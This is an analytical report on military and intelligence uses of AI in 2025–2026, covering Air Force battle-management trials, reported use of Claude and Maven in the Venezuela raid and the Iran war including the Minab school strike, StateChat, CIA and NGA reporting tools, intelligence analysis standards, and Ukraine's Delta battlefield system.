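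The two accounts of the July tests are hard to reconcile. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports a thirtyfold increase in options. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer with the programme, gives figures of ten options against three, about a threefold increase. His times imply that the software was 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at 16 times, according to Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026). The two officers may have been describing different tools or problems, but neither said so.

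The accounts of quality can be partly reconciled. Claude's example of a bad option was the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. The department acknowledged that only 70 percent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, and said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. Software with such faults can still match people if people also make many mistakes, and September's figure of 48 percent suggests they do.

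Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write their own. Because the software ranks its solutions, in practice he would read the first few, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of solutions.

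The September result, 97 percent against 48, is the most striking of the series and needs the most careful reading. The Air Force compared its best tool with its typical person. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), makes clear that the 97 percent is the best tool's result alone, but Collins attributes it to "AI systems" in general. Henley's article does not explain how the judges defined a workable option.

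Ohlund himself gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same 20 or so pages of background, which the operators often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and text in advance so that its software could read them. In a real crisis, somebody would have to redo that work as the data changed.

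Weather is another reason for caution. The September simulation could not fully include it, and staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Weather had caused the error that Claude described in July, so the tools may have done better partly because of this limitation. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The two accounts are compatible because a plan can be incomplete without containing invented facts.

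Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that units can carry out.

The 2026 trials moved towards joining those steps. In May the Air Force combined several tools in a larger experiment called MASH, with Space Force personnel taking part. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" but that the analysis was still under way. He also said the results supported the idea that such teams could give commanders many more viable options (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). He did not give the share of options that judges had found workable.

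In another DASH round in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force member led the crew, which included Air Force battle managers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the organisers collected data on the operators' workload and concluded that both services have to handle too much complex information in too little time. They also tested a faster way of buying software, in which a tool's future users sit on the same floor as its developers.

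## AI tools in the Venezuela and Iran operations of 2026

The Air Force trials don't show how such tools perform in a real operation, where staff get one attempt and the enemy is trying to mislead them. In 2026 US forces reportedly used language models in the raid that captured Venezuela's president and in the war with Iran. Officials have said little on the record about what the models did. Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources quoted in newspapers, so it matters who made each claim.

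### Claude and the capture of Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, in a mission that included bombing several sites in Caracas. Almost six weeks later, on 13 February, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir (republished in To Vima 2026). This delay has caused some confusion, and CSIS dates the capture itself to February.

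Nobody involved confirmed the report at the time. The Defense Department declined to comment. Anthropic would not discuss "any specific operation, classified or otherwise" and said that every use of Claude had to comply with its policies. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The Journal's sources also alleged that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir after the raid how the military had used Claude, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*. If so, at least one Anthropic employee did not know how the military had used the model, as one would expect when it runs on a network Anthropic cannot see.

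The reports do not establish what Claude did in the Venezuela operation. It might have summarised intelligence on Maduro's guards, helped to write the plan, or done something more routine. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) mentions reports that Pentagon leaders planned the mission with AI tools including Claude, but does not specify which part of the plan they used the tools for. The evidence that Claude reached the "used" stage in Venezuela comes from anonymous sources.

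### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

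The total is an average of about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's number.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next five days, to 5 March | About 1,000 | 200 |
| Remaining 32 days | About 11,000 | 340 |
| All 38 days | About 13,000 | 342 |

All the official counts are rounded minimums, and the 5 March count may have lagged behind events. But the daily rate over the last period agrees with a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

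US forces had the Maven Smart System (MSS) throughout, yet the daily rate fell by about four-fifths after the first day and then rose again, so something else must explain most of that variation. Preparation most likely explains the high rate on the first day. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. A force with enough aircraft and missiles can hit 1,000 fixed sites from a finished list in a day, however it made the list. Software that finds and passes on targets quickly should matter more later, when launchers move and planners need to know which sites to hit again.

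Comparisons with earlier campaigns do not isolate the software's effect either. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the operation as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If he meant targets, US forces hit roughly half as many in a comparable period in 2003 with none of these tools. But CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, which implies a limit of about 100 a day. These claims cannot both be right if they refer to the same quantity. The tenfold figure might describe how many new targets one command's staff could find and process in a day, while Cooper was describing a whole attack, most of it planned in advance.

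A fair test would need the same staff, aircraft and target list with and without MSS, and nobody has published one. Al-Monitor reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later credited it with helping to strike the 13,000 targets, though he runs the programme. The growth in users is also limited evidence of how well it performed. Harper quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, as saying MSS had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the war began. But Palantir had already claimed that the number was doubling every six months, so growth during the war was, if anything, slightly slower.

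The number of targets is not a measure of what the strikes achieved. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Sources told Axios that by July Cooper was telling the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

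### What the language models did in Iran

The Washington Post published the most specific account. According to Hvylya's summary of the article, MSS and Claude together suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One unnamed source said the pairing had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, reporting that the model does not directly create targets but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's outside analysis similarly calls Claude an add-on, because the parts of MSS that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes the model as a sophisticated interface that helps the other parts work together. These accounts are consistent with the Post's if the older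 software supplied the candidate targets and coordinates while Claude searched, sorted and described them. A planner could then type a request for all the missile batteries near a port instead of setting filters on a map.

Klare, an outside analyst, describes in more detail how the combined system can list and rank targets. Commanders can ask it for a list by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank the entries by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare does not link these capabilities to a particular day or staff.

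The "courses of action" Klare mentions come from Stanley's public demonstration, so they are ways to strike one target, not alternative plans for the war.

The closest thing to official confirmation that AI was used for summaries is a video briefing on 11 March, in which Cooper said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his command "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could decide faster. He named no model, and his words could equally describe computer vision or a good database. An unnamed Pentagon logistics programmer told a local news site, Week in Worcester, that the department had integrated a Claude-based system with "many core operational decisions". This is a much larger claim, but the programmer's job would not obviously show him how commanders choose targets.

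Department policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One. Drawing on Joshi, it describes a wider process in which intelligence staff also keep a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes. Most reported uses of AI involve the target database, matching weapons to targets and assessing damage. People still asked for the options, gave the legal advice and approved the strikes.

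No one has published how long officers in this war spent on each target, so it is hard to establish how carefully they approved them. Staff could have reviewed sites on a prepared list weeks earlier, so dividing the hours in the first day by 1,000 would not give the time spent on each. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worried that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" because people come to trust what the machine shows them.

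### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry found within a week that American forces were probably responsible.

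The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. A fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as a military target, according to preliminary findings summarised by Just Security. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to the Times's report, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which may be why nobody had looked at the site again.

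Senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date and approved the strikes anyway, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the alerts appeared in the platform on which staff develop targets. Neither account identifies that platform as MSS.

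Investigators also examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and attributed the strike to "human error in wartime". Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor much the same. Some of these people may have wanted to protect a programme they valued.

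Other accounts link AI to the strike. O'Connor refers to press reports that cite over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's part in the strike unclear. Defense One infers from the failure to check the DIA's data that targeting was moving faster than people could verify it.

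Old data and a failure of human review are by far the best-supported explanations. AI may still have contributed, for instance by carrying the DIA's label onto a new list that looked freshly checked, or by leading commanders to demand more targets than their staff could verify. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

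In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. The conclusion concerns two strikes, one on the school and one on a sports centre in Lamerd, which together killed at least 178 civilians, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Anzalone, who writes for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, reports that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That finding is compatible with the old-data explanation, since forces can deliberately target a building they wrongly believe is military. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found US forces had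 acted recklessly.

### The military's reply

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the department was investigating and that "we never target civilians". His office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the inquiry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cooper told Congress in May that the case was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Archived copies of the school's website show it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Stewart and Ali. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us", but he later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible.

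An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, and the command has held it since. The DIA normally does its own full review of the imagery and other intelligence after such a strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one. CNN's sources called that unprecedented and suspected "damage control". A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

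The sources told Cohen that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If the target database held other old labels like the one in Minab, the delay would have left staff who used it with little chance to learn from the mistake.

### Planning for munitions

Commanders could find and strike targets quickly, but the war exposed the gap in 90-day munitions planning that Defense One reported. In September Stanley said the department had underestimated the length of past wars, and asked whether its supply chains could support "that kind of sustained conflict over months, years". He wanted data to help the department prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days.

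At the average pace of the first 38 days, a 90-day campaign would hit about 31,000 targets and a 180-day campaign about 62,000, most of them needing at least one munition. A staff that can see today's targets and the missiles now in range, but not how many replacements will arrive next month, might use scarce long-range missiles in the first week on sites that cheaper bombs could have destroyed later, once the air defences were gone. Faster targeting makes that mistake easier to make. Stanley described a gap in planning data, and did not say that forces in Iran had run out of anything.

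### Before or after the decision to attack

The tools were in use before the first strike on Iran. Newswav reports that MSS helped to identify targets, and staff were adding to the target lists in the weeks before 28 February. Defense One mentions reports that AI was also used in planning the Venezuela raid.

None of the officials, news reports or analysts links an AI tool to the advice Trump received on whether to attack either country. The reporting on the tools also gives no date for his decision on Iran, so it is impossible to tell how much of the target list existed when he decided. A long list could have made a large opening attack look more practical to him, but no source says it did. If an officer used Claude in January or February to draft an option that reached the White House, the public would probably not know.

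## AI assistants in the State Department and the intelligence agencies

Diplomats and intelligence analysts write for the people who decide whether to use force. A target list usually stops with a military commander, but an embassy's report or an intelligence assessment can reach a Cabinet secretary by the next morning. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over "their senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. An analyst who uses a language model delegates part of that work again, and the decision-maker may not know it.

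Much of the work is clerical, such as translating a speech, searching an archive or putting a memo into the required format. Analytic work means judging what another government intends and how sure one can be. The two sometimes overlap. For example, a foreign minister might promise to "answer" a naval patrol, using a verb that can also mean "retaliate". The software's translation will give only one of these meanings, and an analyst who doesn't speak the language will take it as what the minister said. Still, the distinction helps in reading what agencies publish, because they disclose far more about clerical use than about analytic use.

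### StateChat

The State Department's main assistant is StateChat, a chatbot it deployed in 2024 to save diplomats time on research and writing. Staff produced an average of 6,300 cables, the department's formal written reports, a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which pays for government technology projects, put $18.2 million into the department's effort.

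The first version of the State Department's StateChat allowed each user one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and took hours to process an uploaded document, according to an outline of the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) that an outside contributor compiled with ChatGPT. About 150 people tested that version. The number of users reached 8,000 in the next trial, 23,000 after the first quarter of live operation and more than 62,000 by June 2026, according to *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026).

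Staff may use StateChat for sensitive but not classified information. Getting security approval for sensitive data took about a year. According to the playbook outline, this approval lets StateChat draw on cables, internal reports and shared files. The ban on classified material prevents StateChat from using much of the reporting relevant to war.

The 62,000 users are a large share of the department's workforce of about 80,000, but "user" could mean somebody who logged in once. The fund also cites "98% adoption across global posts", and MeriTalk makes clear that this figure refers to diplomatic posts, not employees.

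The fund reports that users save an average of two hours a week and projects that they will save nearly two million hours in 2026. That projection works out to only about 37 minutes a week for each of the 62,000 users, so either many people with accounts rarely use StateChat or the fund counted only some of their tasks. Two hours is still plausible for regular users, because it is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, close to the 5.4 percent that AI users reported in a Federal Reserve Bank study cited by The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

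The department surveyed its own employees in August and September 2025 and received 2,706 usable responses from those who chose to take part. Ninety percent of regular users said StateChat saved them time, but the department warned against drawing statistical conclusions from the results. Regular users who saved no time complained about the quality of the answers, the time spent verifying them and poor connections to other systems. Verification would be a bigger problem in analytic work, where checking a claim about another government can take longer than writing it.

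The State Department said in a June 2025 cable that its chatbot, StateChat, would help choose the officers who sit on diplomats' annual promotion boards, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). StateChat ran on technology from Palantir and Microsoft at the time.

By early 2026 StateChat ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the State Department switched to an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, while Claude's ended in June 2025. GPT-4.1's training data therefore did not cover the US election of November 2024 or the fall of any foreign government after May 2024. Users could still give it recent cables to read, but a diplomat who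 asked for a profile of a foreign cabinet without supplying recent documents might have got ministers who had left office. Coverage of StateChat since then has not named a newer model.

### What the department's inventory lists

Civilian departments publish lists of their AI uses. A copy of the State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) archived that December omits StateChat, which the department had already deployed, so the list was incomplete or out of date. Most of its entries describe clerical tools, such as a bot that fills in procurement records and a program that finds Congress's instructions in spending bills.

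Several entries are closer to policy. The department had put models into SMART, the system its staff use to write and send cables, to pick out names and topics, score each cable's tone and recommend addressees based on past traffic. These recommendations can affect who receives a warning. If an embassy has rarely written to the officer who covers a neighbouring country, the software may not suggest her when that country becomes relevant.

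The inventory's most analytic entry describes statistical models that the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations was developing. They use public political, social and economic data and are meant to predict wars between states, mass mobilisation and mass killings. Such models can show that a country resembles others that went to war, but they can't detect a decision that a ruler recently made in private. The inventory does not link the models to any policy memo.

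The department has since moved towards tools that can take actions as well as answer questions. Its plans include autonomous systems for administrative tasks, emergency response and oversight of foreign aid, according to Executive Gov. The playbook outline mentions more than 120 projects that staff have built on the same platform as StateChat, including crisis-management tools for "life-threatening situations", but does not describe how those tools work. Diplomats can also use Google's Gemini on a separate department network, so StateChat's figures do not cover all their use of AI.

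### The CIA's first AI-generated report

The CIA used AI for routine jobs well before it had language models. Linda Weissgold, who ran the agency's analysis until 2023, described software that translated texts and alerted analysts at home when something important happened. The alert could not describe the event, which was classified, so it only prompted them to come in and look (Fortune, 2024). By 2024 the agency had also given analysts Osiris, a chatbot that summarised unclassified material.

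On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

Other outlets described the report in stronger terms. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it involved no humans, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Either phrase could mean that software wrote every word and an analyst then reviewed it, or that the report went to its readers unchecked. Ellis's reported remarks don't make clear which he meant, and they don't identify the report's subject or readers. It may have been a digest of foreign press articles or a judgment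 about a government's plans.

Ellis said the CIA intends to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. These tools will flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and help draft key judgments. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

He promised that an AI coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments, the short conclusions at the top of an assessment that are often all a busy official reads. An analyst who writes the assessment and then asks for a summary of her conclusions has done the thinking herself, but if she edits judgments the model wrote first, her starting point is the model's output. The CIA has not said publicly which order it intends.

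On the six-stage scale, AI-written reports at the CIA are "used", based on one report, and the AI coworkers are "announced". The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Ellis said that the agency was seeking several suppliers so that no single company could constrain it.

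### Machine-made products and their label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies vision models to the Maven Smart System, has said more publicly about its use of AI than the CIA has. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said that the agency put the standard label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on every AI-generated product. He said that "no human hands" took part in producing or sending out these products, according to Breaking Defense. He thought NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely.

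Executive Gov reports that Whitworth wanted the President, the defense secretary and combatant commanders to understand the label. In another speech that year, he described growing Cabinet-level readership of the agency's work and a nearly eightfold rise in "key publication rates" over three years (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He did not say in that passage how much of the rise came from AI.

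A report that a model produces from imagery is probably narrower than an assessment of intentions. It might say that 14 ships are in a harbour that held nine the day before. Another person can check that count against the image, and NGA can test its models on images where it knows the right answer. Nobody has a similar set of known answers for testing a judgement about whether the ships are about to attack. In 2024 the agency began a pilot to accredit models by common standards for accuracy, location error and the ability to distinguish types of object, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*.

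The label helps only readers who see the original product. If a CIA analyst writes "imagery shows five more ships" in her own report without repeating the label, her readers will not know that no person had looked at the image.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has disclosed less about drafting tools. Its best-known AI project is MARS, a machine-assisted database meant to replace an older one that holds records on foreign forces and military sites. Fixing such records may matter more than having a good chatbot, because a model asked to summarise the DIA's outdated record of the school in Minab would have repeated the label identifying it as military. DIA and NGA are both part of the Defense Department, which GAO notes is exempt from some of the rules on publishing AI inventories.

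The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research is small but briefs the Secretary of State directly. The department's 2024 AI inventory has no entry for the bureau, which may have had no AI tools or may have had classified ones. The bureau cannot use StateChat for its classified assessments.

### One report on its way to the White House

No agency has published an account of how a real report passed through these tools, so the following case is invented. Two neighbouring countries are negotiating over their border, and one has sent 30,000 troops there for an exercise. Over lunch, a deputy minister from that country tells an American diplomat that the troops will go home on the 20th unless the talks fail.

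The diplomat reports the candid remark in a cable. She would probably have to classify it, so she couldn't use StateChat to write it, though she could use StateChat for an unclassified cable on the public side of the talks. Meanwhile, a vision model counts 60 fuel trucks at the troops' camp, up from 20 a week earlier, and software translates an intercepted phone call between two officers.

A CIA analyst arrives to find 400 overnight reports on the region. A model sorts them and condenses the diplomat's cable to "troops to leave on the 20th", omitting the condition about the talks, which she will see if she opens the cable. She then has to decide what the fuel trucks mean, since an army needs fuel both to drive home and to attack. A model could draft this analytic judgment too, perhaps as "the exercise will likely end on schedule". Colleagues in other agencies comment on the draft, an editor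 cuts it to a page, and a briefer gets ninety seconds with the President.

| Step | What a model may do | Public evidence that one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embassy cable | Draft or edit unclassified text, suggest addressees | StateChat is in use; the 2024 inventory lists the addressee tool |
| Satellite image | Detect and count objects, issue a product | NGA issues labelled machine-made products |
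| Foreign-language text | Translate | The CIA used software for this by 2023 |
| Overnight sorting | Alert the analyst, summarise, flag trends | The CIA used alerts by 2023 and plans more |
| Assessment | Draft key judgments | One AI-generated CIA report; drafting assistants planned |
| Review | Check the draft against analytic standards | Planned at the CIA |
| President's briefing | Shorten the assessment | None |

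### What an AI-written draft has to satisfy

The standards in the review step come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which governs analysis across the US intelligence agencies. Its 2015 version requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, several of which require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. The directive applies to the finished product, so an analyst who starts from a model's draft must meet the same requirements.

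It also gives words of probability a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" describes how probable an event is, while "low confidence" describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. The analyst in the example might judge that the troops will likely leave but have low confidence in that judgment, because it rests on one deputy minister who may have been told what to say. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse them.

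A model's draft could fail these standards in ways that are hard to see. Every fact needs a source that a reader can trace, but a language model may add something from its training data, which nobody can cite or assess. It may write "likely" because intelligence reports often use the word, without having estimated a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Its summary can present a minister's claim about what will happen as fact. It can also draw only on the material it has access to, so if the CIA keeps reporting from its best human source in a restricted file, the draft will not be based on all available sources, however complete it looks.

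Models could also help analysts meet some of the standards. Few people enjoy arguing against their own conclusion, but a model can take seconds to write the opposing case that the troops will stay. It can also compare the new assessment with last week's and point out any unexplained change.

The checking tool that Ellis described would probably be good at finding formal errors, such as a judgment without a probability term or a claim without a source. It could not tell whether the deputy minister was lying, and a tired editor may give a draft less scrutiny if it passes every formal check. But human drafts break the rules too, and analysts have little time to look for every missing source. Some in the profession think the whole process has to change. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that the intelligence agencies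 could otherwise become obsolete "before [they know] it".

### The President's Daily Brief and the National Security Council

The President's Daily Brief is a highly classified set of short articles for the President and a few senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles it from the agencies' work, and a briefer usually presents it in person. No public evidence shows that any of its articles began as an AI draft, but the government has not publicly ruled it out. Whitworth said the President needs to understand NGA's label, which suggests that machine-made products can reach the President, though not necessarily through the daily brief. Ellis did not say who read the CIA's AI-generated report.

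Officials have also not disclosed whether National Security Council staff have a language model on their classified systems, which model it might be, or whether anyone has used it on a paper about the use of force. The staff condense the options that go to the President, and a summarising tool would be an obvious temptation for that job.

If the CIA keeps to its timetable, analysts who write for the President's Daily Brief will have AI drafting assistants by about 2028. NGA's label applies only to products that no person has touched, so it would not cover these analysts' work. Under NGA's practice, an analyst could change a few words of a judgment drafted by a model and send it on under her agency's name without having to tell the President that a model drafted it.

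## Battle-management software in Ukraine and NATO headquarters

Ukraine's best-known military software started among soldiers who needed to see where the enemy was. NATO later bought a comparable system for its senior headquarters. Both mainly support *battle management*, which means running a fight already under way. Staff keep a shared picture of the battlefield, assign tasks to units, and follow the results so they can assign the next tasks.

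Staff planning for a whole theatre of war look weeks or months ahead. They might work out whether to hold a city or attack elsewhere, how many brigades each option needs, and when the shells would run out. A battle manager decides which drone crew flies at two o'clock and which gun fires at what the crew finds. Both may use the same map, so heavy use of a battle-management system is not evidence that software helps to write a country's war plans.

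### Delta, from volunteers to the whole army

Delta is a digital map of the battlefield with a growing set of applications. According to CSIS's late-2024 analysis *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began building it in 2016 for soldiers fighting in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry took Delta over in 2023 and now develops it. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered commanders at all levels to use it, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

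Soldiers open the map on phones and tablets, and senior commanders use it with wider access. Centres in eight cities along the front combine reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units. The data is stored on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian strikes, so users need an internet connection. Starlink satellites have provided this at the front.

Besides Delta, the Ukrainian army uses Kropyva, which artillery units adopted early. In a ministry survey, the two were among the three most-used combat systems. They exchange data, but in late 2024 they were not fully integrated.

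At that time Delta's developers hoped to reach 100,000 users. More than 200,000 people have since registered, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports*. That figure includes any accounts that are not used regularly. Officials have given growth rates for units more readily than totals. The number of units using Delta rose by nearly 10 percent in the two months after Shmyhal's order, according to the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*.

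### How a drone video becomes a target on the map

Ukrainian drone crews book flights in Mission Control, a shared schedule that resembles a spreadsheet. They enter the time, place and purpose of each flight, such as looking for artillery. Delta's developers built Mission Control early in the war because drone crews risked jamming one another and competing for radio frequencies. By late 2024, crews were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month.

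A drone sends live video to Vezha, a platform where the crew, artillery units and command posts can watch it together and talk. A territorial-defence battalion built Vezha, and Ukraine's defence ministry improved it and joined it to Delta, its battle-management system, in 2024. Avengers, the ministry's computer-vision software, searches such video for vehicles and weapons. Officials claim it detects one in about two seconds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon*. CSIS reports that Avengers can find camouflaged equipment and tell decoys from real targets, but gives no error rate.

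If the drone finds a howitzer, it appears on Delta's map with its type, an image and details of the source. An artillery officer can contact the person who reported the howitzer and ask whether it has moved. Public descriptions of Avengers don't specify whether a person has to confirm the label Avengers gives the howitzer before it appears on the map.

A commander then assigns a gun or a strike drone to the target. The unit uploads video of the strike, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, check the result. Averre (2026) explains in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that units earn points for verified hits and spend them on new equipment in an online marketplace. The points give units a reason both to record their results and to claim as many hits as they can, so the value of the records depends on the checking.

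In September 2024 the ministry reported that Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or roughly 50,000 a month. At about that time, military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to Delta. The two counts may overlap and probably measure slightly different things, but they suggest that people still reported most of what was on the map. Avengers has since grown and now analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to Averre.

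Delta also has an AI assistant that works as a help desk. A soldier can ask how to draw a route on the map, for example, and get instructions with pictures. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* reports that the assistant handles about a quarter of the questions that users submit through Delta's web interface, and that waiting times for support have fallen to a thirtieth of what they were. The assistant uses only approved documentation, and the ministry does not describe it as suggesting targets or courses of action. In 2024 the developers also told CSIS that they wanted software to turn written reports into objects on the map.

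### What the official numbers measure

Ukraine publishes far more figures on its software than the United States does, though the figures count different things.

| Period | Official figure | Per day | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | More than 2,000 a day | 2,000 | Enemy assets that Delta helps to target |
| Two months from August 2025 | More than 130,000 | About 2,100 | Verified targets destroyed or damaged |
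| January 2026 | 105,798 | About 3,400 | Confirmed drone hits, including shelters and enemy drones |
| June 2026 | 200,218 | About 6,700 | The same |
| October 2026 | 257,264 | About 8,300 | Drone hits |

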